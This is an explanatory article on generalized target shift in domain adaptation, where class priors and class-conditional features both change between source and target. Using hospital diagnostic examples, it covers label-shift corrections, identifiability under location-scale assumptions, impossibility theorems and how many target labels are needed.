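# Generalized target shift: domain adaptation when class priors and class-conditional features both change

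## What is generalized target shift, and how does it differ from label shift and covariate shift?

Generalized target shift occurs when people train a classifier on data from one population and use it on another that differs both in how common each class is and in what members of each class look like. For example, a hospital that adopts a diagnostic model may see the disease more often than the hospital that built the model, and its scanner may render the disease differently. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013) named the problem in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* and compared it with two simpler problems, in which only one of these differences occurs.

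Generalized target shift, label shift and covariate shift are all cases of unsupervised domain adaptation. The developer of a classifier has labelled examples from a source domain, each pairing features X (such as the pixels of a scan) with a label Y (ill or healthy). From the target domain, where people will use the classifier, the developer has only features. "Unsupervised" refers to the missing target labels, which are often too expensive to collect. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of electronic health records, where an expert must read a patient's chart to establish the true disease status.

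Write P_S for probabilities in the source domain and P_T for probabilities in the target domain. The data reveal P_S(X, Y) and P_T(X), up to sampling error, while good prediction needs P_T(Y|X), the probability of each label given the features. The joint distribution of features and labels splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Both equations hold for any distribution. In the second, P(Y) is the class prior, or the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) is the class-conditional distribution, which describes how features vary within a class. The types of shift differ in which of these four factors stay fixed between the domains.

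| | Class priors, P(Y) | Features within each class | Features overall, P(X) | Label given the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | usually change | usually change | change | stays the same |
| Label shift | change | stay the same | usually change | usually changes |
| Conditional shift | stay the same | change | usually change | usually changes |
| Generalized target shift | change | change | usually change | usually changes |

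The word "usually" covers cases where changes happen to cancel. Otherwise, by Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), a change in either the class priors or the class-conditional distributions also changes the distributions in both of the last two columns. Unlabelled target data give direct evidence about only one column, P(X), and all four rows look alike in that column.

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues use "target" to mean Y, the variable to predict, rather than the target domain, so their "target shift" is a shift in the distribution of Y. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "target shift" and "prior probability shift" as other names for label shift, and "label shift" is the least confusing of the three. The 2013 definitions of generalized target shift allowed P(X|Y) to change only "with certain constraints". In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical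 Models*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) use the name for any case where both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change and treat the constraints as a separate assumption, which is the cleaner usage.

### One sign, two hospitals

Suppose 10% of patients at the source hospital have a disease, and a certain sign on a scan appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 ill and 180 healthy patients show the sign, so the probability of illness given the sign is 80/260, or about 0.31.

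At the target hospital the prevalence is 30%. If the sign's two rates stay the same, 240 ill patients and 140 healthy ones show it, and the probability of illness given the sign rises to 240/380, or 0.63. This is label shift, because only the prevalence has changed. A patient with the sign, who would probably have been healthy at the source hospital, is probably ill at the target.

Suppose the target hospital also has a new device, which detects the sign in 90% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. The counts become 270 and 280, and the probability falls to 270/550, or 0.49. This is generalized target shift. With the new device and the old prevalence of 10%, which is conditional shift, the probability would be 0.20. Here the higher prevalence raises the probability and the new device lowers it, so an analyst who adjusts for only one of these changes can get an estimate that is far off.

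Real sites can differ much more. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD, a company that makes breast imaging software. Patient age and ethnicity also differed, and every model in the study performed worse outside the original institution.

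### The causal reading

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues justify their choice of factorization with a causal idea from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). That paper assumes that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect carry no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Its standard example is handwriting. A person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces an image. The label therefore causes the features, and a digit classifier predicts a cause from its effect, which the paper calls anticausal prediction.

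In an anticausal problem, P(Y) and P(X|Y) are independent of each other, and P(Y|X) depends on both. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are independent and uniformly distributed. The average of X given Y is a straight line, but the average of Y given X is a bent curve whose shape depends heavily on the distribution of Y. A model of P(Y|X) therefore becomes outdated whenever the class priors change, even if the mechanism P(X|Y) stays the same.

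The causal diagrams for the different shifts follow once the domain, D, enters as a further variable:

- Label shift: D → Y → X. The domain acts on the label alone, as an epidemic does.
- Conditional shift: Y → X ← D. The domain acts on the mechanism that produces the features from the label, as a new scanner does.
- Generalized target shift: Y → X, with arrows from D to both. The epidemic and the new scanner arrive together.

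Covariate shift fits the opposite direction, D → X → Y, in which the features cause the label. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting how cells splice genetic material from the genomic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be stable enough for P(Y|X) to carry over.

Y can be read as causing X when Y is a disease and X its symptoms, or when Y is an object and X its photograph. This reading does not always suit medical data, because the causal direction depends on where the labels came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by editing the image beforehand. If a biopsy supplied the diagnosis of a skin lesion, editing the photograph would not have changed the label, which stands in for the disease that caused the image. If a doctor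 wrote "suspicious" after looking at the same photograph, editing it could have changed the label, so the image caused the label. Outlines that a specialist draws around a tumour also come from the image. Labels from radiology reports are hard to classify, since the radiologist may have seen blood tests too.

Knowing the correct causal direction is not enough to tell which shift applies, because the way patients end up in a dataset also matters. Zhang, Gong and colleagues describe clinics that receive patients according to symptom severity. The disease still causes the symptoms, but the sorting depends on the symptoms, X, so P(X) changes across the clinics while P(Y|X) stays fixed, which is covariate shift. If an unobserved variable affects both X and Y, neither label shift nor covariate shift strictly holds. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) concede this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label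 Shift with Black Box Predictors*, though they think label shift may still be a good approximation in finite samples.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that shifts in several components at once are "more common than not" in healthcare. They open with a hypothetical but plausible case in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital and reweighting the data hardly improves the results. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements instead.

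### The two standard corrections

Most corrections start with reweighting. A classifier's average loss in the target domain equals a weighted average of its loss in the source domain, where the example (x, y) has weight P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y). Computing this ratio directly requires target labels. The simpler assumptions of covariate shift and label shift each make part of the ratio cancel.

Under covariate shift P(Y|X) cancels, which leaves

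weight(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

Lipton and colleagues credit this weighting to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. An analyst can estimate the weights from unlabelled features alone. The method requires a stable P(Y|X), and any features that occur in the target domain must also be possible in the source domain, because reweighting cannot supply missing examples. Zhang, Gong and colleagues remark that this condition on the features often fails.

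Reweighting can help even when P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, because a simple model fitted to limited data tends to be accurate where the source examples are dense, and the weights shift that accuracy to where the target examples are. In the hospital example with label shift, patients with the sign get a weight of 0.38/0.26, or 1.46, and patients without it get 0.84. But every patient with the sign has the same weight, whether ill or healthy, so the estimated probability of illness given the sign stays at 0.31, while the true value is 0.63. The method cannot correct this error because it assumes that P(Y|X) does not change.

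Under label shift P(X|Y) cancels instead, and the weight depends only on the class:

w_y = P_T(Y=y) / P_S(Y=y)

The denominator is easy to count. The numerator is the hard part, and Lipton and colleagues get at it through the mistakes of an ordinary classifier f. If the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, then f also makes each kind of mistake at the same rate within each class. The share of target examples that f assigns to class i must therefore equal the sum, over the true classes y, of P_S(f(X)=i, Y=y) multiplied by w_y. Put the joint probabilities in a matrix C (the joint confusion matrix, with predictions as rows and true classes as columns) and the target shares in a vector μ, and the whole system reads

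C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ

In the hospital example, let f predict "ill" whenever the sign is present. With the old device and a prevalence of 30%, the equations are

0.08 w_ill + 0.18 w_healthy = 0.38

0.02 w_ill + 0.72 w_healthy = 0.62

and the solution is w_ill = 3 and w_healthy = 0.78. These are the right values: 30% divided by 10%, and 70% divided by 90%. Multiplying the source probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69 by these weights, and rescaling them to sum to one, gives 0.63 for illness given the sign.

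The method requires three things: label shift itself, at least some source examples of every class that occurs in the target domain, and an invertible C. The classifier may be biased or fairly inaccurate, so long as its predictions tell the classes apart to some degree. Accuracy still pays. With n source and m target examples and k classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights, with high probability, by a constant times

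(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how far C is from being non-invertible. If f cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest source class. In practice the analyst trains f on half of the source data, estimates C on the other half, solves for w, sets any negative weights to zero and retrains with the weights in place.

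Research on label shift has since refined these estimates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names the confusion-matrix method and a maximum-likelihood method as the state of the art for correcting a classifier after training. The maximum-likelihood method starts from the source priors, uses them to adjust the classifier's probabilities on the target examples, averages the results to get new priors, and repeats until the priors stop changing. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, it needs reasonably accurate predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues extend inference to continuous labels and aim for the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach.

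Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show that with 100 examples from each domain, prediction sets built to contain the true label 90% of the time fall well short of that if the analyst ignores sampling error in the estimated weights. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ and keep all the non-negative weights compatible with those intervals. Linear programming then finds the lowest and highest weight for each class. These ranges are valid in finite samples and provably no wider than those of the earlier method, which solved the system by elimination on intervals.

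This correction assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed. With the new device in the hospital example, 55% of target patients show the sign, so the right-hand sides of the two equations become 0.55 and 0.45. The equations still have a plausible-looking solution, w_ill = 5.83, but it implies a prevalence of 58% when the true prevalence is 30%. The corrected probability of illness given the sign is then 0.85, which is further from the true value of 0.49 than the uncorrected 0.31 was. More data would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove this error.

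Lipton and colleagues recommend their estimator as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold, which seems too generous given this case. They suggest comparing the reweighted source features with the target features as a check, but the check passes here because the reweighted source data show the sign in exactly 55% of patients. Without a further assumption about how P(X|Y) can change, we cannot tell from these data whether the population is sicker or the device is more sensitive.

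## What can unlabelled target data establish, and what can they not?

With enough unlabelled target data, an analyst can learn the target feature distribution P_T(X) as precisely as they like. But P_T(X) blends the two things that generalized target shift leaves unknown. It is a mixture of the class-conditional distributions, each weighted by its class prior:

P_T(x) = Σ_y P_T(y) P_T(x|y)

Under label shift the source data supply P_T(x|y), so the priors are the only unknowns. With two classes the equation then has one solution, provided the two class-conditional distributions differ. (With more classes, none of the distributions may be a weighted combination of the others.)

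If the class priors and class-conditional distributions can both change freely, infinitely many pairs of them give the same target feature distribution P_T(X). Multiplying P_T(X) by any conditional distribution P(Y|X) gives a valid joint distribution with that feature distribution and its own class priors and class-conditional distributions. Each choice of P(Y|X) describes a different target population, but unlabelled data have the same distribution in all of them. This holds for any number of features and any sample size.

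Without an additional assumption, the observed data cannot reveal even the overall frequency of a class in an unlabelled population. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) note this in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, which studies how to estimate that frequency. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* draws the same conclusion for predicting individual labels.

### Four explanations of one number

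At the source hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and the sign appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If half of the patients at the target hospital show the sign, each row of this table describes conditions that would produce exactly that proportion.

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sign among the ill | Sign among the healthy | P(ill given sign) | Error of the label-shift rule | Error of the best rule |
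|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| Generalized target shift | 20% | 90% | 40% | 0.36 | 34% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 17% | 92% | 42% | 0.31 | 36% | 17% |
| Reversed sign | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

Suppose an analyst assumes label shift. Solving 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5 then gives a prevalence π of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of illness is 0.8 for patients with the sign and 0.2 for the rest, so the analyst diagnoses illness whenever the sign is present.

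In the second row, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 is also 0.5. If this row is true, the label-shift rule misdiagnoses the 32% of patients who are healthy but show the sign and the 2% who are ill without it, or 34% in total. The best rule is to diagnose everyone as healthy, which is wrong for 20% of patients. That rule would be wrong for 50% of patients if the first row were true, so the analyst cannot adopt it as a safe default.

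The third row comes from keeping the source hospital's P(Y|X). It nearly coincides with the second, although the assumption behind it is quite different.

An algorithm that matches feature distributions can produce the kind of error in the fourth row. Vega and Greiner (2022), in *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, consider a case where the class priors stay the same and each domain's features are an affine transformation of some common features. They try to undo the transformations by matching the means and covariances of the two domains. This leaves a rotation or reflection undetermined, so they choose the one that brings the two feature distributions closest together. Sometimes the best match lays one class in the source domain on top of the other class in the target domain, which they call "anti-alignment". The feature distributions then match, but a classifier trained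 on the source does very badly on the target. To address this, they run the algorithm from several starting points, train a classifier on each resulting alignment, and keep the one with the lowest error on a few labelled target cases.

A partial restriction rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. Suppose the device's manufacturer guarantees that the sign appears in 80% to 95% of ill people and 20% to 40% of healthy people. Solving the mixture equation at the extremes of these ranges gives a prevalence between 18% and 50%, which rules out the fourth row but not the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that the target P(X|Y) does become identifiable when it can change only in certain parametric ways, such as a location-scale change. The next five sections cover this and other restrictions.

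### Testing the label-shift assumption

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift. If the sign's rates among patients with and without the disease have not changed, the share of target patients who show it must lie between 20% and 80%, whatever the prevalence. A share of 90% would therefore rule out label shift, unless sampling error could explain the excess over 80%. In general, label shift requires the target feature distribution to be a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions.

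Richer features make this requirement stricter. Suppose the scan can show no sign, a faint sign or a clear sign, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 among the ill and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among the healthy. Every mixture of the two groups then has a faint sign in 30% of patients, so a target hospital where 40% show one would contradict label shift. With k classes, the possible mixtures form a (k − 1)-dimensional set within the (m − 1)-dimensional space of distributions over m feature values. When m is much larger than k, most conceivable changes in the features would take the target outside the set of mixtures.

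A test follows directly: find the mixture of source classes that best fits the target data, and ask whether the remaining gap is larger than sampling error would produce. Vaz and colleagues provide a test of a slightly weaker condition and say that they know of no other for this family of assumptions. Their estimator of the frequency of class 1 uses a numerical summary g(X), which might be a classifier's output:

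θ = (average g in the target − average g in source class 0) / (average g in source class 1 − average g in source class 0)

This requires only that g(X), not all of X, keep the same distribution within each class. Under that condition, the squared error is of order 1/n_L or 1/n_U, whichever is larger, where n_L and n_U are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases. No estimator can improve on that rate in general. Extra unlabelled cases therefore help only until the size of the labelled sample limits the accuracy.

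The choice of summary also determines whether a test can detect a violation of label shift. The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues has as many equations as unknown weights, so it fits perfectly whether or not label shift holds, and the only possible warning is a negative weight. If 90% of target patients show the sign, for example, the equations imply a prevalence of 117% and a negative weight for the healthy class. Negative weights are usually set to zero, which removes this warning. Using the classifier's full range of predicted probabilities instead of its predicted class gives more equations than unknowns, so a violation can produce a detectably bad fit.

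A good fit does not confirm label shift. The first two rows of the table fit equally well, and adding the faint sign would not distinguish them if the new device left the overall share of faint signs at 30%. A bad fit does not show what changed. With a very large sample, a test may also reject label shift over a discrepancy too small to affect predictions.

Some procedures that look like tests of label shift assume that P(X|Y) is fixed. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists one that compares the source class priors with the estimated target priors. This comparison can detect a change in the priors if the assumption holds. But if the target hospital has the new device and the same 10% prevalence, 45% of its patients show the sign instead of 26%, and the test wrongly indicates that prevalence has changed. If the prevalence instead triples to 30% while a worse device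 halves the sign's rate among the ill to 40%, the share of patients with the sign stays at 26%, and the test does not detect the change in prevalence.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows how the conclusion depends on which distribution is assumed fixed. If P(X|Y) is fixed, a change in P(X) implies a change in P(Y). If P(X) is fixed, the paper's test statistic can detect a change in P(Y|X). The guarantee against false alarms requires one of these two conditions, but it holds even if the predictive model is inaccurate.

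Some shifts do not change the distribution of the features. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which only the target labels change, because some are wrong at random. If 10% of cases are positive and a fifth of all labels flip, then 26 of every 100 cases are labelled positive, and 18 of those 26 have the features of negatives. P(Y) and P(X|Y) have both changed, so this is generalized target shift, but no comparison of source and target features could detect it.

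Covariate shift is even harder to test than label shift. P(Y|X) can stay the same however P(X) changes, so no unlabelled target sample can rule out covariate shift. According to the 2019 review, neither assumption can be verified without target labels, so it is impossible to predict how well a method will do on a given dataset.

### Impossibility theorems

The classic formal results concern a learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, as here. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two tasks in which the learner sees identical data, but reweighting the source examples makes learning succeed on one and fail on the other.

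Suppose the source features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target features are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a threshold and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. On the source data the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of cases above 0.9, but it predicts 0 for every target case. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only the cases above 0.9, which have label 1, so the threshold moves to 1 and the learner predicts 1 for every target case.

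The learner has the same data whether the target labels are all 1, as covariate shift implies, or all 0. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in the first case but raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

Ben-David and colleagues then ask which assumptions would guarantee success, and examine three:

- covariate shift;
- a small distance between the two feature distributions, where the distance is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any region on which two of the available classifiers disagree;
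- a single available classifier with low error in both domains.

A 2006 result shows that the second and third assumptions together are enough. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If the learner has only covariate shift and one of the other two, then for some pairs of source and target feature distributions every algorithm fails, however many examples it gets, because some labelling consistent with the assumptions gives it a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

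The proof for the case of similar feature distributions uses points on a fine grid. The source occupies the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered points. Refining the grid makes the distance between the two distributions arbitrarily small. Two possible targets are one with label 1 at every even point and one with label 0 at every even point. Both satisfy covariate shift, because they agree with the source wherever the source has data. Any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% on one of them.

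In this example, the source and target occupy different points. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving each missing point a tiny probability would make the distributions overlap without changing the phenomenon, and that two samples from a large feature space are unlikely to share points anyway. If the distributions overlap and data are unlimited, the covariate shift assumption determines the answer. Under generalized target shift, the answer is undetermined even then, because the learner cannot assume that P(Y|X) is the same in the target as in the source.

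Domain adaptation can work when the two domains have similar feature distributions and one classifier does well in both. An analyst can estimate the distance between the feature distributions from unlabelled data, but needs target labels to check whether such a classifier exists.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes the assumptions stronger still, supposing that some classifier in a small, known class makes no errors on the target. Even then, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible feature values grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out two such theorems. One holds even if the distance between the feature distributions is zero, and the other assumes instead that labels vary smoothly with the features. Ben-David and Urner also prove that unlabelled target data can help when an assumption links the two domains.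 In some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled target cases, and the number of labelled source cases needed falls to what ordinary learning requires.

### How many target labels are enough?

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to prediction sets and calculates how many labels are needed to overcome the problem. A prediction set lists the plausible labels for a case. The set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time within every class, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on rare ones. The method gives each case a score for each class, where a low score means a good match, and includes every class whose score falls below that class's threshold. The right threshold for a class is the 90th percentile of the scores of its target members,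 which depends on P_T(X|Y).

The impossibility result compares two target populations with the same feature distribution. In both, region A holds 20% of all cases, and region B does not overlap it. In the first population, class c makes up 20% of cases, all of them in B. In the second, class c also includes every case in A, so its frequency is 40% and half its members are in A, where scores for class c are higher than in B. The populations therefore differ in both the class prior and the class-conditional distribution.

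A rule without target labels must treat the two populations alike. To reach 90% coverage of class c in the second population, it must include c in at least 80% of the sets in A, even if it always includes c in B. Those inclusions in A are useless in the first population, where they add 0.16 labels to the average set. Han and colleagues prove the general version for any rule, including randomized ones. A rule could meet the coverage requirement without target labels by listing every label for every case, so the theorem limits only how informative the sets can be.

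Labelled target cases supply the missing percentiles. With K classes and a tolerance of ε on each threshold, the total number of labels required grows in proportion to

K log K / ε²

or log K / ε² per class if the labels are divided equally. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. The factor log K is the price of getting all the thresholds right at once. For the lower bound, Han and colleagues pair up the classes and give each pair a hidden sign that determines which of its two thresholds is higher. A procedure that gets every threshold right must have identified every sign, and it cannot do that with fewer labels than this order.

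The procedure sorts the labelled scores in each class and picks one as a threshold, high enough to give 95% confidence in all the classes together. If a class has too few labels, it sets the threshold to infinity, so the class appears in every set. With 60 classes, finite thresholds require at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. By the same formula, two classes need at least 42 each. The sets are still large at these minimums. In an action-recognition study with 60 classes, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target calibration, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, the ratio was 2.25.

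Rare classes increase the number of labels needed. With 345 classes, the minimum is 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. If the analyst labels that many randomly chosen target cases, and the most common class is ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds remain infinite on average.

Source labels are sometimes good enough for setting thresholds, but it is hard to know when. Han and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each class, both set on source data. When the domain changed from clip art to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. In a transfer between two action-recognition datasets recorded with different sensors, coverage of the worst class stayed near zero, and the source thresholds alone did not indicate in advance which result to expect.

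These label counts apply to recovering every threshold with no assumption about the shift, and the lower bound does not cover methods that choose adaptively which cases to label. An analyst who only wants to compare two specific explanations may need far fewer labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test for this comparison. The analyst fixes a set of class weights before seeing the target labels. As each labelled case arrives, they divide the corrected model's probability for the true label by the original model's, and multiply the ratio into a running product. If the original model's probabilities are right, this product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the analyst can check it after every case and stop as soon as it exceeds 20.

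For the first two rows of the table, the logarithm of the product rises by 0.38 per patient on average if label shift is true, and it should pass log 20 after about eight labelled patients. If the second row is true, it falls by 0.28 per patient on average. A few labels can therefore distinguish the two rows, which no amount of unlabelled data can do.

Choi cautions that passing the test supports a correction but doesn't show that it is exactly right. Passing also doesn't establish that the change is label shift. Suppose the target hospital has a prevalence of 30% and the new device, and the analyst knows the prevalence and uses the correct class weights. For patients with the sign, the corrected probability of illness is 0.14 too high, while the original was 0.18 too low. The corrected model predicts slightly better on average, so it will pass the test after roughly 120 patients, even though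 P(X|Y) has changed.

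## How does the location-scale assumption make the problem solvable, and when does it fail?

The approach in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* lets every class change, but only by stretching and moving. For each class y there must be constants w(y) and b(y) such that

w(y) X + b(y), computed for source members of class y, has the distribution P_T(X | Y=y)

Here b(y) holds one offset per feature, and w(y) is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each feature by its own constant. Each class has its own offsets and multipliers, and the class priors can change too. With 20 features and two classes, the analyst has to find 80 constants and one prior, whereas an unrestricted P_T(X|Y) could take unlimited forms.

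Within each class, every feature keeps the shape of its distribution. A feature with one peak and a long right tail still has one peak and a long tail in the target, though the tail points left if the multiplier is negative. The features also keep their dependence on one another. Two features with a correlation of 0.6 in the source have the same correlation in the target, or −0.6 if exactly one multiplier is negative. The assumption rules out new peaks, stronger or weaker correlations, and rotations that mix features.

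The location-scale assumption also rules out the hospital example as described so far. A yes-or-no sign takes only the values 0 and 1, and the only location-scale changes that preserve both values either leave them as they are or swap them. Neither change can raise the sign's rate among the ill from 80% to 90%.

The assumption does suit a continuous measurement. Suppose the scan gives a score that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and doctors record the sign as present when the score is above zero. Rates of 80% and 20% then correspond to average scores of 0.84 among the ill and −0.84 among the healthy. The new device's rates of 90% and 40% correspond to averages of 1.28 and −0.25, so it adds 0.44 to the scores of the ill and 0.59 to those of the healthy.

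The full distribution of scores also carries more information than the share of patients with the sign. The distribution is symmetric if half of the target patients are ill and the device is unchanged, but skewed if 20% are ill and the device is new. Half of the patients show the sign in both cases, but the shape of the distribution distinguishes them. The scores still can't rule out a reversed sign, in which the ill average −0.84 and the healthy 0.84, because with equal numbers of each, the distribution is exactly the same as if nothing had changed.

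### The identifiability theorem

Let π_y and p_y be the true target prior and class-conditional distribution of class y. A candidate explanation consists of other priors q_y and other class-conditional distributions p′_y, which the analyst obtains by stretching and moving the source classes. The linear-independence condition concerns sums of the form

Σ_y (α_y p_y + β_y p′_y) = 0

It requires that, for any coefficients α_y and β_y, such a sum is zero only if each class's term is zero.

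Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues covers generalized target shift with finitely many classes. It assumes that the target classes are location-scale changes of the source classes, every target class occurs in the source, and the condition holds for all candidates. Under these assumptions, any candidate that reproduces the target feature distribution P_T(X) has the correct class priors and class-conditional distributions.

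The proof is short. Both the truth and the candidate reproduce P_T(X), so their difference is zero:

Σ_y (π_y p_y − q_y p′_y) = 0

This is a sum of the kind above, with α_y = π_y and β_y = −q_y. By the condition, π_y p_y = q_y p′_y for each class separately. Both p_y and p′_y are probability distributions with a total of 1, so adding up each side over all feature values gives π_y = q_y. Dividing by the prior then gives p_y = p′_y. (If a class does not occur in the target, its prior comes out as zero and its class-conditional distribution remains unknown, which does no harm.)

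The location-scale assumption limits the candidate class-conditional distributions, and the linear-independence condition ensures that only one explanation using those candidates fits. Without the limit, a candidate for class 0 could be the true distribution of class 1, and the condition would always fail. If the priors are known to be unchanged, as under conditional shift, it is enough that the differences p_y − p′_y, weighted by the known priors, do not cancel across classes.

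The theorem does not identify the constants themselves. For example, if a feature follows a normal distribution centred on zero, adding 1 to it and subtracting it from 1 give the same distribution. This does not affect prediction, which needs only the priors and the class-conditional distributions.

The condition holds, for example, when a single feature is normally distributed in class 0 and uniformly distributed over an interval in class 1. Any combination of shifted and rescaled uniform distributions is zero outside some bounded range. A combination of two normal distributions cannot be zero throughout a range unless it is zero everywhere, so the two classes can never cancel. The analyst can therefore use the shape of each class's distribution to identify which part of the target belongs to it.

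### Two normal classes

Two classes with the same shape violate the condition. Suppose that in the source domain class 0 follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and class 1 follows N(4, 1), in equal shares. The target features follow

0.7 N(1, 1) + 0.3 N(5, 1)

There is only one way to split this mixture into two normal parts, but either source class can move to either part:

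| Explanation | Class 0 moves | Class 1 moves | Target prior of class 1 | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept | from 0 to 1 | from 4 to 5 | 0.3 | (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 |
| Order swapped | from 0 to 5 | from 4 to 1 | 0.7 | (5² + 3²)/2 = 17 |

Both explanations are pure location changes and reproduce the target exactly. If the explanation that keeps the classes in order is true, the terms in the proof are 0.7 N(1, 1) − 0.3 N(5, 1) for class 0 and 0.3 N(5, 1) − 0.7 N(1, 1) for class 1, which are nonzero but sum to zero.

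If the classes kept their order, the source classifier, with its threshold at 2, misclassifies 11% of target cases. A label-shift correction based on that classifier's confusion matrix estimates the prior of class 1 at 41% and reduces the error only to 10%, because it adjusts the class priors but not the feature distributions within each class. The correct location-scale explanation gives a threshold of 3.2 and reduces the error to 2%. The swapped explanation gives the same threshold but reverses the labels, so its error is 98%.

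If k classes all have the same shape and occupy k distinct places in the target, there are k! ways to match classes to places that explain the target data, which is over 3.6 million for ten classes.

Classes whose shapes differ only slightly satisfy the condition but are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose class 1 follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. With a suitable scale, its cumulative probabilities differ from those of a normal distribution by at most about 0.01. In the example above, the swapped explanation would then differ from the target's cumulative distribution by at most about 0.007. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest such gap, would need roughly 40,000 target cases to detect it, even with perfect knowledge of the source. The theorem does not account for this difficulty because it assumes unlimited data.

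An analyst can check for classes that might be confused using only the labelled source data, by subtracting each class's mean from its features, dividing by the standard deviations, and comparing the results. Any two classes that look alike after this step are interchangeable. With three or more classes, passing this check isn't enough, because a mixture of two single-peaked classes might match a class with two peaks.

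### What the penalty on large changes decides

The estimator that accompanies the theorem compares distributions through kernel embeddings and penalizes multipliers w(y) far from 1 and offsets b(y) far from 0. In the example, all the multipliers are 1, so the penalty is proportional to the average squared offset, which is 1 if the classes keep their order and 17 if they swap. The theorem does not apply here, so only the penalty leads the estimator to choose the explanation in which the classes keep their order.

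This is a sensible choice if devices and populations usually change a little at a time. But it is an additional assumption, and the target data cannot check it. With two source classes of equal size whose spreads do not change, the swapped explanation costs more than the order-kept one by

(m₁ − m₀)(t₁ − t₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the source means and t₀ < t₁ are the positions of the two target parts. In the example this is 4 × 4 = 16. With one feature it is positive whenever m₀ < m₁, so the penalty always favours keeping the order, however far the classes have moved. With several features the product becomes a dot product. The penalty then favours the matching in which the line from class 0 to class 1 has turned by less than 90 degrees. Least-effort transport maps, the subject of a later section, have a similar preference, known as cyclical monotonicity.

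Classes do sometimes cross, as in magnetic resonance imaging, where the fluid around the brain is dark on T1-weighted scans and bright on T2-weighted scans, while white matter changes from bright to dark. The swapped explanation would be the right one for adapting a classifier that told fluid from white matter by brightness alone between the two kinds of scan. If the classes in the numerical example had really crossed, the unadapted classifier would be wrong on 89% of target cases, and the rule chosen with the penalty would be wrong on 98%.

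### When correlations settle the matter

With several features, the correlations within each class can distinguish the classes, as shape does with one feature. A diagonal w(y) can change the sign of a correlation but not its strength. Suppose both classes are normal, and two features have a correlation of 0.8 in class 0 and 0.2 in class 1. A component of the target distribution with a correlation of 0.8 must then be class 0, wherever it lies. The linear-independence condition holds, and the classes can be told apart even if they really cross. Correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 don't distinguish the classes unless the analyst requires positive multipliers, because reversing the sign of one feature turns one correlation into the other.

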